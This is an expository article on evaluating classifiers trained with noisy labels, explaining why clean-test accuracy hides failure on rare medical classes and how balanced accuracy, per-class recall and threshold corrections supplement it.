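# Evaluating models trained on noisy labels: the limits of clean-test accuracy and the metrics that supplement it

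## How models trained on wrong labels are usually scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "diseased" and "healthy". Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. In most large datasets, some of the labels are wrong. A *noisy label* is one that may differ from the example's true class, and a branch of machine learning studies how to get good classifiers from data with many noisy labels. Researchers in this field compare methods mostly by their accuracy on a *clean test set*, a collection of examples kept out of training whose labels they take to be correct.

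### Where the wrong labels come from

In medicine, wrong labels come mainly from the difficulty of diagnosis. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*. They found that, in studies that measured it, disagreement between experts or between one expert's repeated readings ranged from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset.

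Expert time is also expensive, so dataset builders often use software to extract labels from written reports. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients, got its training labels this way (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*). If the software misses the "no" in "no effusion", it records an effusion the patient does not have.

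Crowdsourcing, which means paying many non-experts to label examples online, is cheaper still. It works tolerably for everyday photographs and less well for pathology slides, which take training to read. Error rates are substantial outside medicine too. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

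### Patterns of label error

Two datasets can contain the same share of wrong labels and still differ in where the errors fall. Under *symmetric noise*, errors occur at the same rate in every class. Under *class-conditional noise*, which many papers call "asymmetric", the rate depends only on the example's true class. Under *instance-dependent noise*, the rate depends on features of the individual example, such as how ambiguous the image is. The table gives invented rates for a two-class problem.

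| Pattern | Chance that a diseased case carries the label "healthy" | Chance that a healthy case carries the label "diseased" |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 20% | 20% |
| Class-conditional | 30% | 5% |
| Instance-dependent, clear image | 5% | 1% |
| Instance-dependent, ambiguous image | 45% | 25% |

Researchers describe symmetric and class-conditional noise with a *transition matrix* T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. In the class-conditional case above, the "diseased" row of T is (0.70, 0.30) and the "healthy" row is (0.05, 0.95). A single matrix can't describe instance-dependent noise, because the label probabilities can differ between images of the same class.

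The same quoted noise rate can mean different shares of wrong labels. In the survey's definition, symmetric noise at rate τ mislabels a fraction τ of the examples, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, and note that both conventions are in use. Under their convention, a quoted rate of 50% makes 45% of labels wrong with ten classes and 25% with two.

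Real labeling errors look most like instance-dependent noise. Song and colleagues cite a statistical test that ruled out image-independent noise in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from shopping websites. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examined human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and found that annotators make more mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. Networks also fitted these human errors more easily than artificial errors introduced at the same rate.

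### Early learning and memorisation

Deep neural networks have enough capacity to fit entirely random labels. However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual cases. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explained this order through the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. At the start, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. Once the model fits that majority, its contribution fades and the wrong labels dominate the gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear model.

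In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after giving 40% of the images a wrong label. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the network still predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on clean test images peaked at about that time, at 96.5%. By epoch 200, the network reproduced the wrong label for 98.0% of the mislabelled images, and clean-test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%.

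Networks usually fit the clean labels before the noisy ones, but there are exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks can fit the noisy labels first when each update uses the whole training set instead of the usual small batch. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes some experiments in which deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had completely memorised the random labels, so stopping early would have left them with a higher test error.

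### What the main remedies do

*Robust losses* change the penalty that training minimises. The usual penalty, cross entropy, is −log f, where f is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Its gradient weights each example by 1/f, so an example with f = 0.01 counts 100 times as much as one with f = 1. This helps if the example is hard but correctly labelled, and does damage if the label is wrong. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed the penalty (1 − f^q)/q instead, with q between 0 and 1. At q = 0.7 the same example gets a weight of about 4. Setting q = 1 weights all examples equally, which is the most robust choice in theory, but the model then learns poorly. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it never got past 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross entropy reached 39.92% in seven.

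*Transition-matrix methods* model the label errors explicitly. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes a "forward" correction, which passes the model's prediction through T before comparing it with the recorded label during training. If the model gives an image a 0.90 probability of disease, the class-conditional rates in the table imply that its recorded label is "diseased" with probability 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.635. The 0.635 is compared with the recorded label, and the 0.90 remains the estimate of the truth. T is normally unknown, so the paper estimates it by finding examples that almost certainly belong to a given class and taking the class probabilities that a network trained on the noisy labels assigns to them. The paper reports that this estimate is the bottleneck, and the approach assumes that the noise is class-conditional.

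*Small-loss selection* exploits the early-learning phase. If the model fits correct labels first, the examples with a low loss early in training are probably the correctly labelled ones, and training can continue on those alone. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side, and in every batch each network is trained on the examples that had the lowest loss under the other. This exchange keeps a network's selection mistakes from feeding directly back into its own training. The share of examples kept starts at 100% and falls over ten epochs to one minus the noise rate, which the user has to know or estimate. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 91.32% test accuracy, compared with 66.05% for ordinary training. Small-loss selection can also discard unusual examples that are correctly labelled, because they too produce a high loss.

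DivideMix keeps the suspicious examples but removes their labels. To find them, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, one for probably clean examples and one for probably mislabelled ones. Here too, two networks sort the data for each other. DivideMix then applies *semi-supervised learning*, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, and uses the networks' averaged predictions as stand-in labels. In the medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues, on tissue images with 50% instance-dependent noise, DivideMix reached 92.29% at its best epoch and ordinary training 76.63%.

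### Scores, decisions and the confusion matrix

All the percentages so far are based on decisions, but a classifier outputs a *score* for each example, a number that is often a probability, such as 0.72. To turn scores into decisions, somebody sets a *threshold* and treats every example that scores above it as positive. Benchmarks with many classes skip the threshold and take the class with the highest score. With two classes whose probabilities sum to one, taking the highest score is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

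A *confusion matrix* sorts the decisions by true class. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, 100 of them diseased, and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Model's decision: diseased | Model's decision: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The basic rates come straight from the cells:

- *Prevalence*, the share of examples that are truly positive: 100/1,000 = 10%.
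- *Sensitivity*, also called *recall*, the share of true positives that the model finds: 80/100 = 80%.
- *Specificity*, the share of true negatives that the model clears: 855/900 = 95%.
- *Precision*, the share of the model's positive calls that are truly positive: 80/125 = 64%.
- *Accuracy*, the share of all decisions that are right: (80 + 855)/1,000 = 93.5%, a figure to which the 900 healthy cases contribute far more than the 100 diseased ones.

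If lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the model find 90 of the diseased cases and raise 135 false alarms, sensitivity rises to 90%, while specificity drops to 85%, precision to 40% and accuracy to 85.5%. The model and its scores haven't changed, but every rate in the list except prevalence also depends on the threshold. AUC, discussed in a later section, is calculated from the scores without choosing a threshold.

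### The standard protocol

Researchers usually start with a dataset whose labels they trust, corrupt the training labels at a chosen rate, leave the test labels alone, train the model, and report its accuracy on the test set. Han and colleagues ran a typical experiment of this kind. They used a transition matrix to corrupt the training labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at rates of 20%, 45% and 50%, then trained for 200 epochs. For each method, they averaged the accuracy on the 10,000 untouched test images over the last ten epochs.

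Song and colleagues give the measure as

test accuracy = (number of test examples with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / (number of test examples),

where ŷᵢ is the model's predicted class for example i and yᵢ its true class. Their account of why the field adopted it is short: accuracy on clean, unseen examples falls sharply when a network overfits the false labels. The measure served, in other words, as a detector of memorisation.

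Clean-test accuracy works well for choosing between networks, while agreement with the noisy training labels works badly. In the MNIST experiment with 40% wrong labels, the network matched 59.1% of its training labels at epoch 5, when it was near its best, and 98.7% at epoch 200, when it had lost almost a third of its clean-test accuracy. Choosing by agreement with the training labels would therefore have selected the worse network. Held-out examples with equally noisy labels would be a fairer test, but even a perfect classifier could score only about 60% on them.

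Artificial corruption has the further attraction of control. The researcher sets the rate and the pattern and knows exactly which labels are wrong, so it is possible to check the machinery inside a method as well as its result. Co-teaching's authors, for example, also report "label precision", the share of the selected training examples whose labels are correct. (This describes the selection step and has nothing to do with the precision of the classifier's positive calls.)

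Medical studies follow the same plan in two ways, according to Wei and colleagues. Some add errors to the training labels and treat the original labels as correct. Others train on labels that were already noisy and test on a verified set. Eight board-certified radiologists labelled the test set for CheXpert. For DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, the clean labels come from an expert consensus and the noisy ones from community health workers. Wei and colleagues prefer verified test data wherever they exist. For simulations, they favour instance-dependent noise, which they found researchers rarely use.

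Plain accuracy suited the benchmarks on which the field developed. MNIST and CIFAR have classes of equal or nearly equal size, and mistaking a 3 for an 8 is no worse than mistaking a 7 for a 1. Song and colleagues call the common assumption of equally distributed classes "quite strong" for data collected at scale. Medical research has nonetheless adopted accuracy largely unchanged. Ma and colleagues rank ten methods by classification accuracy across seven medical datasets, only one of which has classes close to equal in size.

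## How accuracy hides failure on rare classes

Choosing between models by clean-test accuracy makes sense if four premises hold:

1. The test set has the same mix of classes as the cases the model will meet in use.
2. All errors cost the same.
3. The people who use the model will apply the same threshold as the people who tested it.
4. The test labels are correct, and every class has enough of them.

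If the test set represents future cases, accuracy estimates the share of them that the model will get right. If all errors are also equally bad, that share is all anyone needs to know. MNIST and CIFAR come close to meeting both conditions, but in medicine either can fail. Even when the test set has exactly the same mix of classes as future cases, accuracy can mislead because it gives a rare disease very little weight.

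### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose a test set has N examples, N_c of them in class c, and the model gets k_c of those right. Accuracy is the total of the k_c divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by N_c gives

accuracy = Σ (N_c / N) × (k_c / N_c) = Σ (share of class c) × (recall of class c).

With two classes this becomes

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

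At 5% prevalence, accuracy weights sensitivity by 0.05 and specificity by 0.95, so a one-point gain in specificity offsets a 19-point loss in sensitivity. The table applies the formula to three invented models and a test set of 20,000 images, 1,000 of them diseased.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
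| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 200 | 950 | 94.25% | 0.875 |
| B, always "healthy" | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 95.0% | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.995 | 800 | 95 | 95.5% | 0.5975 |

Model A detects 80% of disease cases but has lower accuracy than a rule that does not use the image. Model C has the highest accuracy, even though it misses four times as many patients with the disease as A. C's sensitivity is 60 points lower than A's, which reduces its accuracy by 3 points, but its specificity is 4.5 points higher, which adds 4.3 points.

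A model is more accurate than the "always healthy" rule only if its correct positive calls outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision must be above 50%. Model A makes 800 correct positive calls and 950 false alarms, so it is less accurate than the rule.

C does make fewer errors than A (895 against 1,150), and it would be the better choice if a missed disease were no worse than a false alarm. A later section assigns a weight to each type of error. The ranking also depends on the mix of classes. A becomes more accurate than C once prevalence exceeds about 7%, and at 10% its accuracy is 93.5% against C's 91.6%. Two hospitals could therefore choose different models if one tested them on its ordinary patients and the other on a collection enriched with disease cases.

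### Per-class recall and balanced accuracy

The simplest remedy is to look at each class's recall before averaging. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification* to find out whether wrong labels in some classes harm the others. Their "per-class accuracy" is the number of correct predictions for a class divided by the number of test examples in it, which is recall. They corrupted the training labels of every class but one and tracked recall on the remaining class. On CT images of organs, which look quite different, recall for the left lung held up even when all the other labels were wrong. On colon tissue, where the classes look alike, recall for the uncorrupted class varied widely, and for smooth muscle it rose as the other labels got worse. Noise in other classes can evidently affect a class with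 perfect labels, so its recall needs checking too.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the per-class recalls. With K classes, each class has a weight of 1/K whatever its size. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. A rule that always predicts the same class scores 1/K, which is 50% with two classes and about 14% with seven. In the table, A is well ahead on balanced accuracy, and C is not far above the constant rule. Khanal and colleagues used the average of the recalls to choose among their trained models because their classes differed in size. The organisers of the international skin-lesion challenge described in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models* also scored entries by balanced accuracy.

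Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences in precision. A model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 scores 0.875, the same as A, but at 5% prevalence only 20% of its positive predictions are correct, compared with 46% for A. The average can also depend heavily on a few images. If the rarest of seven classes has 23 test examples, each one changes that class's recall by 4.3 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 0.6. Balanced accuracy also still depends on the decision threshold.

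Wrong labels in the test set pull the score towards 0.5. Let α be the share of test images labelled "diseased" that are really healthy, and β the share of those labelled "healthy" that are really diseased. If the noise is class-conditional, then

measured balanced accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5).

With 5% prevalence and 20% of the test labels flipped at random, the factor in the first bracket is only 0.16. The three models would score 0.560, 0.500 and 0.516. They keep their order, but telling them apart reliably would take a much larger test set. Instance-dependent noise can change their order, because a model can gain credit for making the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test images.

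### Why noise hits rare classes hardest

The factor is so small because α is large: most of the images labelled "diseased" are in fact healthy. The same thing happens to training data. Here are 20,000 training images with 5% prevalence, after random flips of 20% of the labels:

| | Labelled "diseased" | Labelled "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly diseased | 800 | 200 |
| Truly healthy | 3,800 | 15,200 |
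| Share of these labels that are correct | 17% | 99% |

Both classes have the same noise rate, but 20% of a very large class is a large number of images, and they all end up in the small one. The disease also stops looking rare, since 23% of the images now carry its label. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, point out that this undermines the standard techniques for unequal classes, because those techniques rely on the recorded labels to identify the rare ones. ("Long-tailed" data have a few large classes and many small ones.)

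Even when wrong labels are spread across many classes, they can outnumber the correct labels in a rare class. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, published 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, including 6,705 nevi (ordinary moles) and only 115 dermatofibromas (harmless nodules). Symmetric noise at 20% would leave 92 dermatofibromas correctly labelled and give the same label to about 330 other lesions, so only about 22% of the dermatofibroma labels would be correct.

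### How small-loss selection discards the rare class

Small-loss selection, which is meant to clean up such data, can instead remove most of the correctly labelled examples of the rare class. For example, one batch of 200 images from the noisy training set above contains 154 labelled "healthy", two of them wrongly, and 46 labelled "diseased", eight of them correctly.

1. Early in training, the network has learned how common each label is but can't yet recognise the disease. It gives every image a 23% probability of "diseased" and a 77% probability of "healthy".
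2. Every image labelled "diseased" therefore has a loss of −log 0.23 = 1.47, and every image labelled "healthy" has a loss of −log 0.77 = 0.26. At this stage the loss depends on which label an image carries and has nothing to do with whether the label is correct.
3. Co-teaching, set to a noise rate of 20%, drops the 40 images with the highest loss. All 40 come from the 46 labelled "diseased". If the network can't tell those 46 apart, about one of the eight correctly labelled patients survives the cut. The two patients wrongly labelled "healthy" have a low loss, so they stay.
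4. The network now trains on three diseased images, two of which carry the label "healthy". It learns little about the disease, the next correctly labelled patients also have a high loss, and the selection drops them as well.

Co-teaching's second network doesn't protect rare classes if it has the same bias as the first. But Co-teaching phases in its discarding of examples over the first ten epochs. In that time, the networks may learn a rare class with a distinctive appearance, though probably not one that resembles the common class.

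Researchers describe such a selection with two ratios. The *clean ratio* is the share of selected examples whose labels are correct, which the Co-teaching paper calls label precision. The *coverage ratio* is the share of all correctly labelled examples that the selection keeps. Like accuracy, these ratios can hide failure on a rare class when computed over all classes. In the batch above, both are 153/160, or 96%, but among images labelled "diseased", the clean ratio is one in six and the coverage ratio is one in eight.

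*Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) reports that networks learn to recognise the common classes first and tend to mistake examples of rare classes for common ones, which makes loss a poor guide to which labels are wrong. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) reports that after ten epochs of training on a noisy version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size, mislabelled images from the largest class tended to have a smaller loss than correctly labelled images from the smallest.

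Within a single recorded class, the mislabelled images in that experiment still had larger losses, so the paper recommends comparing losses only between examples that carry the same label. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) makes the same recommendation. But Lu and colleagues found that correct and incorrect examples within a rare class had nearly the same losses, because the network assigned both to the common classes. They argue that earlier work made the problem too easy by assuming a similar share of wrong labels in every class. The disagreement is probably one of degree. Selecting examples class by class stops the common class from crowding out the rare one, but the network must still have learned something about the rare class, which is hard when only 17% of its labels are correct.

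Selecting examples that appear clean can exclude a rare class entirely. Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, ran Co-teaching on ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight classes, with half the training labels wrong. It identified 0% of the dermatofibromas as clean. Choosing part of the selection by how much an example's gradient varies over several epochs raised this to 20%, with a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs. This criterion is not a general solution, since the best setting at 40% noise didn't use it at all.

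### LNMBench on skin lesions

The medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues, which they named LNMBench and released in December 2025, is the broadest test of these methods on medical images. It compares plain cross-entropy training with ten noisy-label methods:

- two that estimate a transition matrix, T-Revision and VolMinNet;
- two that make training itself more robust, SCE (through its loss) and CDR (by limiting updates to the parameters that seem to be fitting noise);
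- four based on small-loss selection: Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR;
- two that combine selection with semi-supervised learning: DivideMix and DISC, which also relabels some of the examples it rejects.

The seven datasets cover six types of imaging. PathMNIST (colon tissue) has classes of similar size, while DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (abdominal CT) do not. Ma and colleagues added artificial noise to these four at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. This noise was either symmetric or instance-dependent. The other three, DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ (retinal photographs) and CheXpert, already contained real-world labelling errors. The researchers used the same type of network for every method and ran each method three times.

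Ma and colleagues generated the instance-dependent noise using a classifier trained on the clean test images. Each training image had its own chance of getting a wrong label, and the classifier's probabilities for the remaining classes determined which label it got. A melanoma that looks like a mole was therefore likely to be labeled "nevus", a mistake a human reader might also make.

DermaMNIST is a reduced-resolution version of HAM10000, so about 67% of its images are nevi (6,705 of 10,015). *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) found a similar mix of diagnoses in the training and test sets, so a model that always answers "nevus" would score about 67% on the test set. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this version of the dataset, justifies using accuracy on the grounds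 that its collection has "no severe class imbalance", but DermaMNIST's largest class is 58 times the size of its smallest.

The table shows average test accuracy over the last five epochs, the measure by which LNMBench ranks the methods.

| Method | 20% instance-dependent noise | 50% instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always "nevus" | about 67% | about 67% |
| Plain training | 79.97% | 55.43% |
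| CDR | 81.95% | 57.77% |
| DISC | 79.49% | 68.19% |
| Co-teaching | 73.08% | 65.65% |
| CoDis | 72.81% | 61.31% |
| DivideMix | 66.72% | 66.86% |

At 20% noise, Co-teaching reached 73% accuracy but had zero recall on two of the seven classes, 3 and 6. The *DermaMNIST* documentation lists these as dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. They make up 257 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only about 2.6 points. Balanced accuracy couldn't have exceeded 5/7, or 71%, even with perfect recall on the other five classes.

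The selection ratios explain the zeros. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled nevi, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled example of the two missing classes, because their losses were higher than those of most mislabelled images. In the other four classes, it kept most of the correctly labelled examples but also many mislabelled ones. DISC discarded all the correctly labelled dermatofibromas. The examples it selected from the other rare classes were fairly clean, but it selected fewer of them as training went on. It did best on nevi, because its relabelling gave nearly all of them the correct label.

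At 50% noise, accuracy is misleading. Co-teaching beat plain training by 10 points, DivideMix by 11 and DISC by 13. (The advantage nearly disappears if each method is judged at its best epoch, as a later section explains.) But DISC, CoDis and Co-teaching had lower recall than plain training in most classes. The improvement in accuracy came from the nevi, which have a weight of 0.67. A 15-point increase in nevus recall is therefore enough to raise accuracy by 10 points if gains and losses in the other classes cancel out, and a larger increase can offset a net loss in those classes.

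None of the methods was much more accurate than labelling every image "nevus". DISC scored about one point above that baseline, Co-teaching scored about one point below it, and DivideMix was level with it at both noise rates. Ma and colleagues don't report DivideMix's recall by class. It may have recognised some rare lesions at the expense of nevi, but its accuracy is no evidence that it did.

### Long-tailed tissue images and diabetic eyes

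The skin results alone don't prove that unequal class sizes are the cause, because skin lesions may be harder to tell apart. Ma and colleagues therefore made an unequal version of PathMNIST. They removed training images so that each class was about 56% the size of the one before, and the largest was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the original PathMNIST, with 20% instance-dependent noise, the methods they examined class by class all beat plain training in every class. On the unequal version, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than plain training (87.58% and 88.23%, compared with 82.53%) but did worse than it on the rare classes. CDR beat plain training in every class, yet its overall accuracy, 87.13%, was slightly lower than Co-teaching's.

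This is fairly strong evidence because the images and the type of noise stayed the same while the class sizes changed. The training set also got smaller, which could account for some of the effect.

With real labelling errors, the neglected classes can be the ones that matter most. DRTiD grades diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from normal to proliferative, the most advanced stage. Plain training and DISC had similar accuracy, at 46.36% and 45.22%, but DISC recognised only the normal eyes and had near-zero recall on all four grades of disease. Co-teaching, at 38.25%, matched plain training on the three mildest grades and failed completely on the two most severe. SCE reached 56.01% accuracy and had higher recall than plain training on every grade but one.

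The results for Kaggle DR+, a larger set of retinal photographs, look similar but are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues report that DISC had the highest recall on normal eyes and nearly zero on the rest, while Co-teaching matched plain training on normal eyes and failed completely on the rest. Since accuracy is the sum of the per-class recalls weighted by class frequency, DISC should have the higher accuracy, but their table lists 54.00% for DISC and 62.35% for Co-teaching. The per-class results and the overall scores probably come from different runs or epochs, so this dataset is weaker evidence than DRTiD. On CheXpert, the three methods examined class by class beat plain training only on the most common of the five conditions.

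Ma and colleagues also tried a remedy that combines separate selection thresholds for common and rare classes with a more robust loss and softened training labels. On DRTiD, it raised DISC's accuracy from 45.22% to 57.18%. They report the improvement as overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of it came from the severe grades.

### Weak subgroups within a class

A class's recall is itself a weighted average of the recalls for the different kinds of patient in that class. A recall of 0.80 could mean 0.85 for 90% of the patients and 0.35 for the other 10%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it averages the recalls of whole classes.

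Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and faulty images from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin-disease photographs that also records skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They then trained a model on types 1 and 2 and tested it on the others. With 114 possible diagnoses, overall accuracy was 14.42%. Accuracy was 17.18% for type 3 and 9.29% for type 6, a nearly twofold difference that the overall figure does not show. Each figure covers all diagnoses, so the mix of diseases in each group may account for part of the gap.

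Small-loss selection can make such gaps worse. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, warns that it may remove correctly labelled examples that are merely ambiguous or complex. If these come mostly from one group of patients, that group loses training data much as a rare class does. A table of per-class recalls won't show the effect on that group.

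### Would a balanced test set solve the problem?

One possible fix is to test on equal numbers of examples from each class. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) did this with the nevi and melanomas in HAM10000. The study started with 5,403 nevi and 614 melanomas, so always answering "nevus" would be right for 90% of the images (the paper gives 88%). It set aside 200 of each for testing, which lowers the accuracy of always answering "nevus" to 50%.

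If a test set has the same number of images in every class, each class counts equally and accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Both can still rise while several classes get worse. This happened on the thinned version of PathMNIST, which has nine classes. Ma and colleagues describe thinning only the training images, which leaves the test classes much closer to equal in size.

A balanced test set also doesn't reflect how rare a class is in actual use. For model A in the first table, 94% of positive calls would be correct on a balanced test set, but only 46% would be correct in a clinic with 5% prevalence. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs the second figure.

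Balancing the test set also wastes scarce data. DermaMNIST's test set has 2,005 images, of which about 23 are dermatofibromas. Cutting all seven classes to 23 would leave 161 images. It is better to keep all the images, calculate recall for each class, and average the recalls. This gives the same expected balanced accuracy with less random error. Reports should give the number of images next to each recall, because estimates from small classes are imprecise. A model that gets none of 23 dermatofibromas right could still have a true recall of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

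## How label noise shifts the decision threshold

A model can do badly at a threshold of 0.5 because it ranks cases poorly, giving many healthy patients higher scores than diseased ones, or because it ranks them well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Accuracy drops in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy which problem a model has. Poor ranking calls for better data or training, while a developer can fix a misplaced threshold by changing one number. Noisy training labels often cause a misplaced threshold, because class-conditional noise rescales the probabilities a model learns without changing their order.

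### Clean and noisy probabilities

Take a two-class problem. The *clean probability* p is the chance that a case with given features is truly positive, and the *noisy probability* q is the chance that its recorded label is positive. Write ρ₊ for the positive flip rate, the share of true positives that carry a negative label, and ρ₋ for the negative flip rate, the share of true negatives that carry a positive one. A case can get a positive label in two ways. It is positive and keeps its label, with probability (1 − ρ₊)p, or it is negative and its label flips, with probability ρ₋(1 − p). Adding the two gives

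q = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this straight line for class-conditional noise in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018). It runs from ρ₋, for a case that is certainly negative, to 1 − ρ₊, for one that is certainly positive. If the two flip rates sum to less than 1, q rises with p. If they sum to exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and above 1, q falls as p rises. The "forward" correction described earlier uses the same line during training.

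*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that q still rises strictly with p when the training set's class mix also differs from the real population's, although the relationship is then no longer linear. A model that has learned q therefore ranks cases exactly as a model that has learned p would, and the two have the same AUC on clean test labels.

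Instance-dependent noise can change how cases are ranked, because each kind of case has its own linear relation between clean and noisy probability. Suppose the flip rates are 5% and 1% for clear images and 45% and 25% for ambiguous ones, as in the earlier example. A clear image with a clean probability of 0.30 has a noisy probability of 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.29. An ambiguous image with a clean probability of 0.20 has a noisy probability of 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.31, so it ranks higher. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip rates to sum to less than 1 for every individual case, which keeps each label informative. The ranking changes here even though both kinds of image meet that condition.

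### When 0.5 is the wrong threshold

Suppose 40% of the positive training cases are labeled negative, perhaps because the software that reads the reports misses findings, and all negative cases are labeled correctly. If p is the probability that a case is positive and q is the probability that it is labeled positive, then q = 0.6p. A model that has learned q gives a score above 0.5 only if p is above 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. To flag every case that is more likely positive than negative, the threshold must be lowered to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

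The table follows 1,000 invented test cases through this model.

| Cases | Clean probability | Truly positive | Model's score | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.03 | negative | negative |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.18 | negative | negative |
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.36 | negative | positive |
| 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.48 | negative | positive |
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.57 | positive | positive |

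At a threshold of 0.5, the model detects 95 of the 295 positives, a sensitivity of 32%, and its accuracy is 79.5%. At 0.3, it detects 235 of them, or 80%. Specificity falls from 99% to 91%, and accuracy rises to 87.5%. If a second model ranked the cases less well but reached 83% accuracy at 0.5 because that threshold happened to suit it, it would score higher on a benchmark that fixes the threshold there.

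Putting p = 0.5 into the line gives the general threshold for best accuracy,

threshold on q = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2,

which Menon and colleagues and Natarajan and colleagues both give. For any other clean threshold t, Natarajan and colleagues show that the matching threshold on q is ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t. The next table applies both formulas. Its last column is for a clean threshold of 1/21, or 0.048, which comes up below.

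| Flip rates (positives, negatives) | Range of q | Clean probability at which q = 0.5 | Replacement for 0.5 | Replacement for 0.048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 40%, 0% | 0 to 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.029 |
| 30%, 5% | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.375 | 0.081 |
| 0%, 40% | 0.40 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 20%, 20% | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

A model with an uncorrected threshold misses patients when noise mostly mislabels positives as negatives, and raises false alarms when noise mostly mislabels negatives as positives. If at least half the positives are mislabeled and no negatives are, q, the probability that the recorded label is positive, never exceeds 0.5, so a model that has learned q perfectly flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5.

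### Symmetric noise protects 0.5 and nothing else

When the two flip rates are equal, they cancel in the formula, and 0.5 remains the correct threshold whatever the rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that if noise leaves the most likely class of every case unchanged, a classifier has the best possible accuracy on noisy labels exactly when it has the best possible accuracy on clean ones. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, show that an ideal network trained with cross entropy keeps its accuracy under symmetric noise at any rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, that limit is 90%. A benchmark that uses symmetric noise and scores models by accuracy is therefore unlikely to reveal threshold problems.

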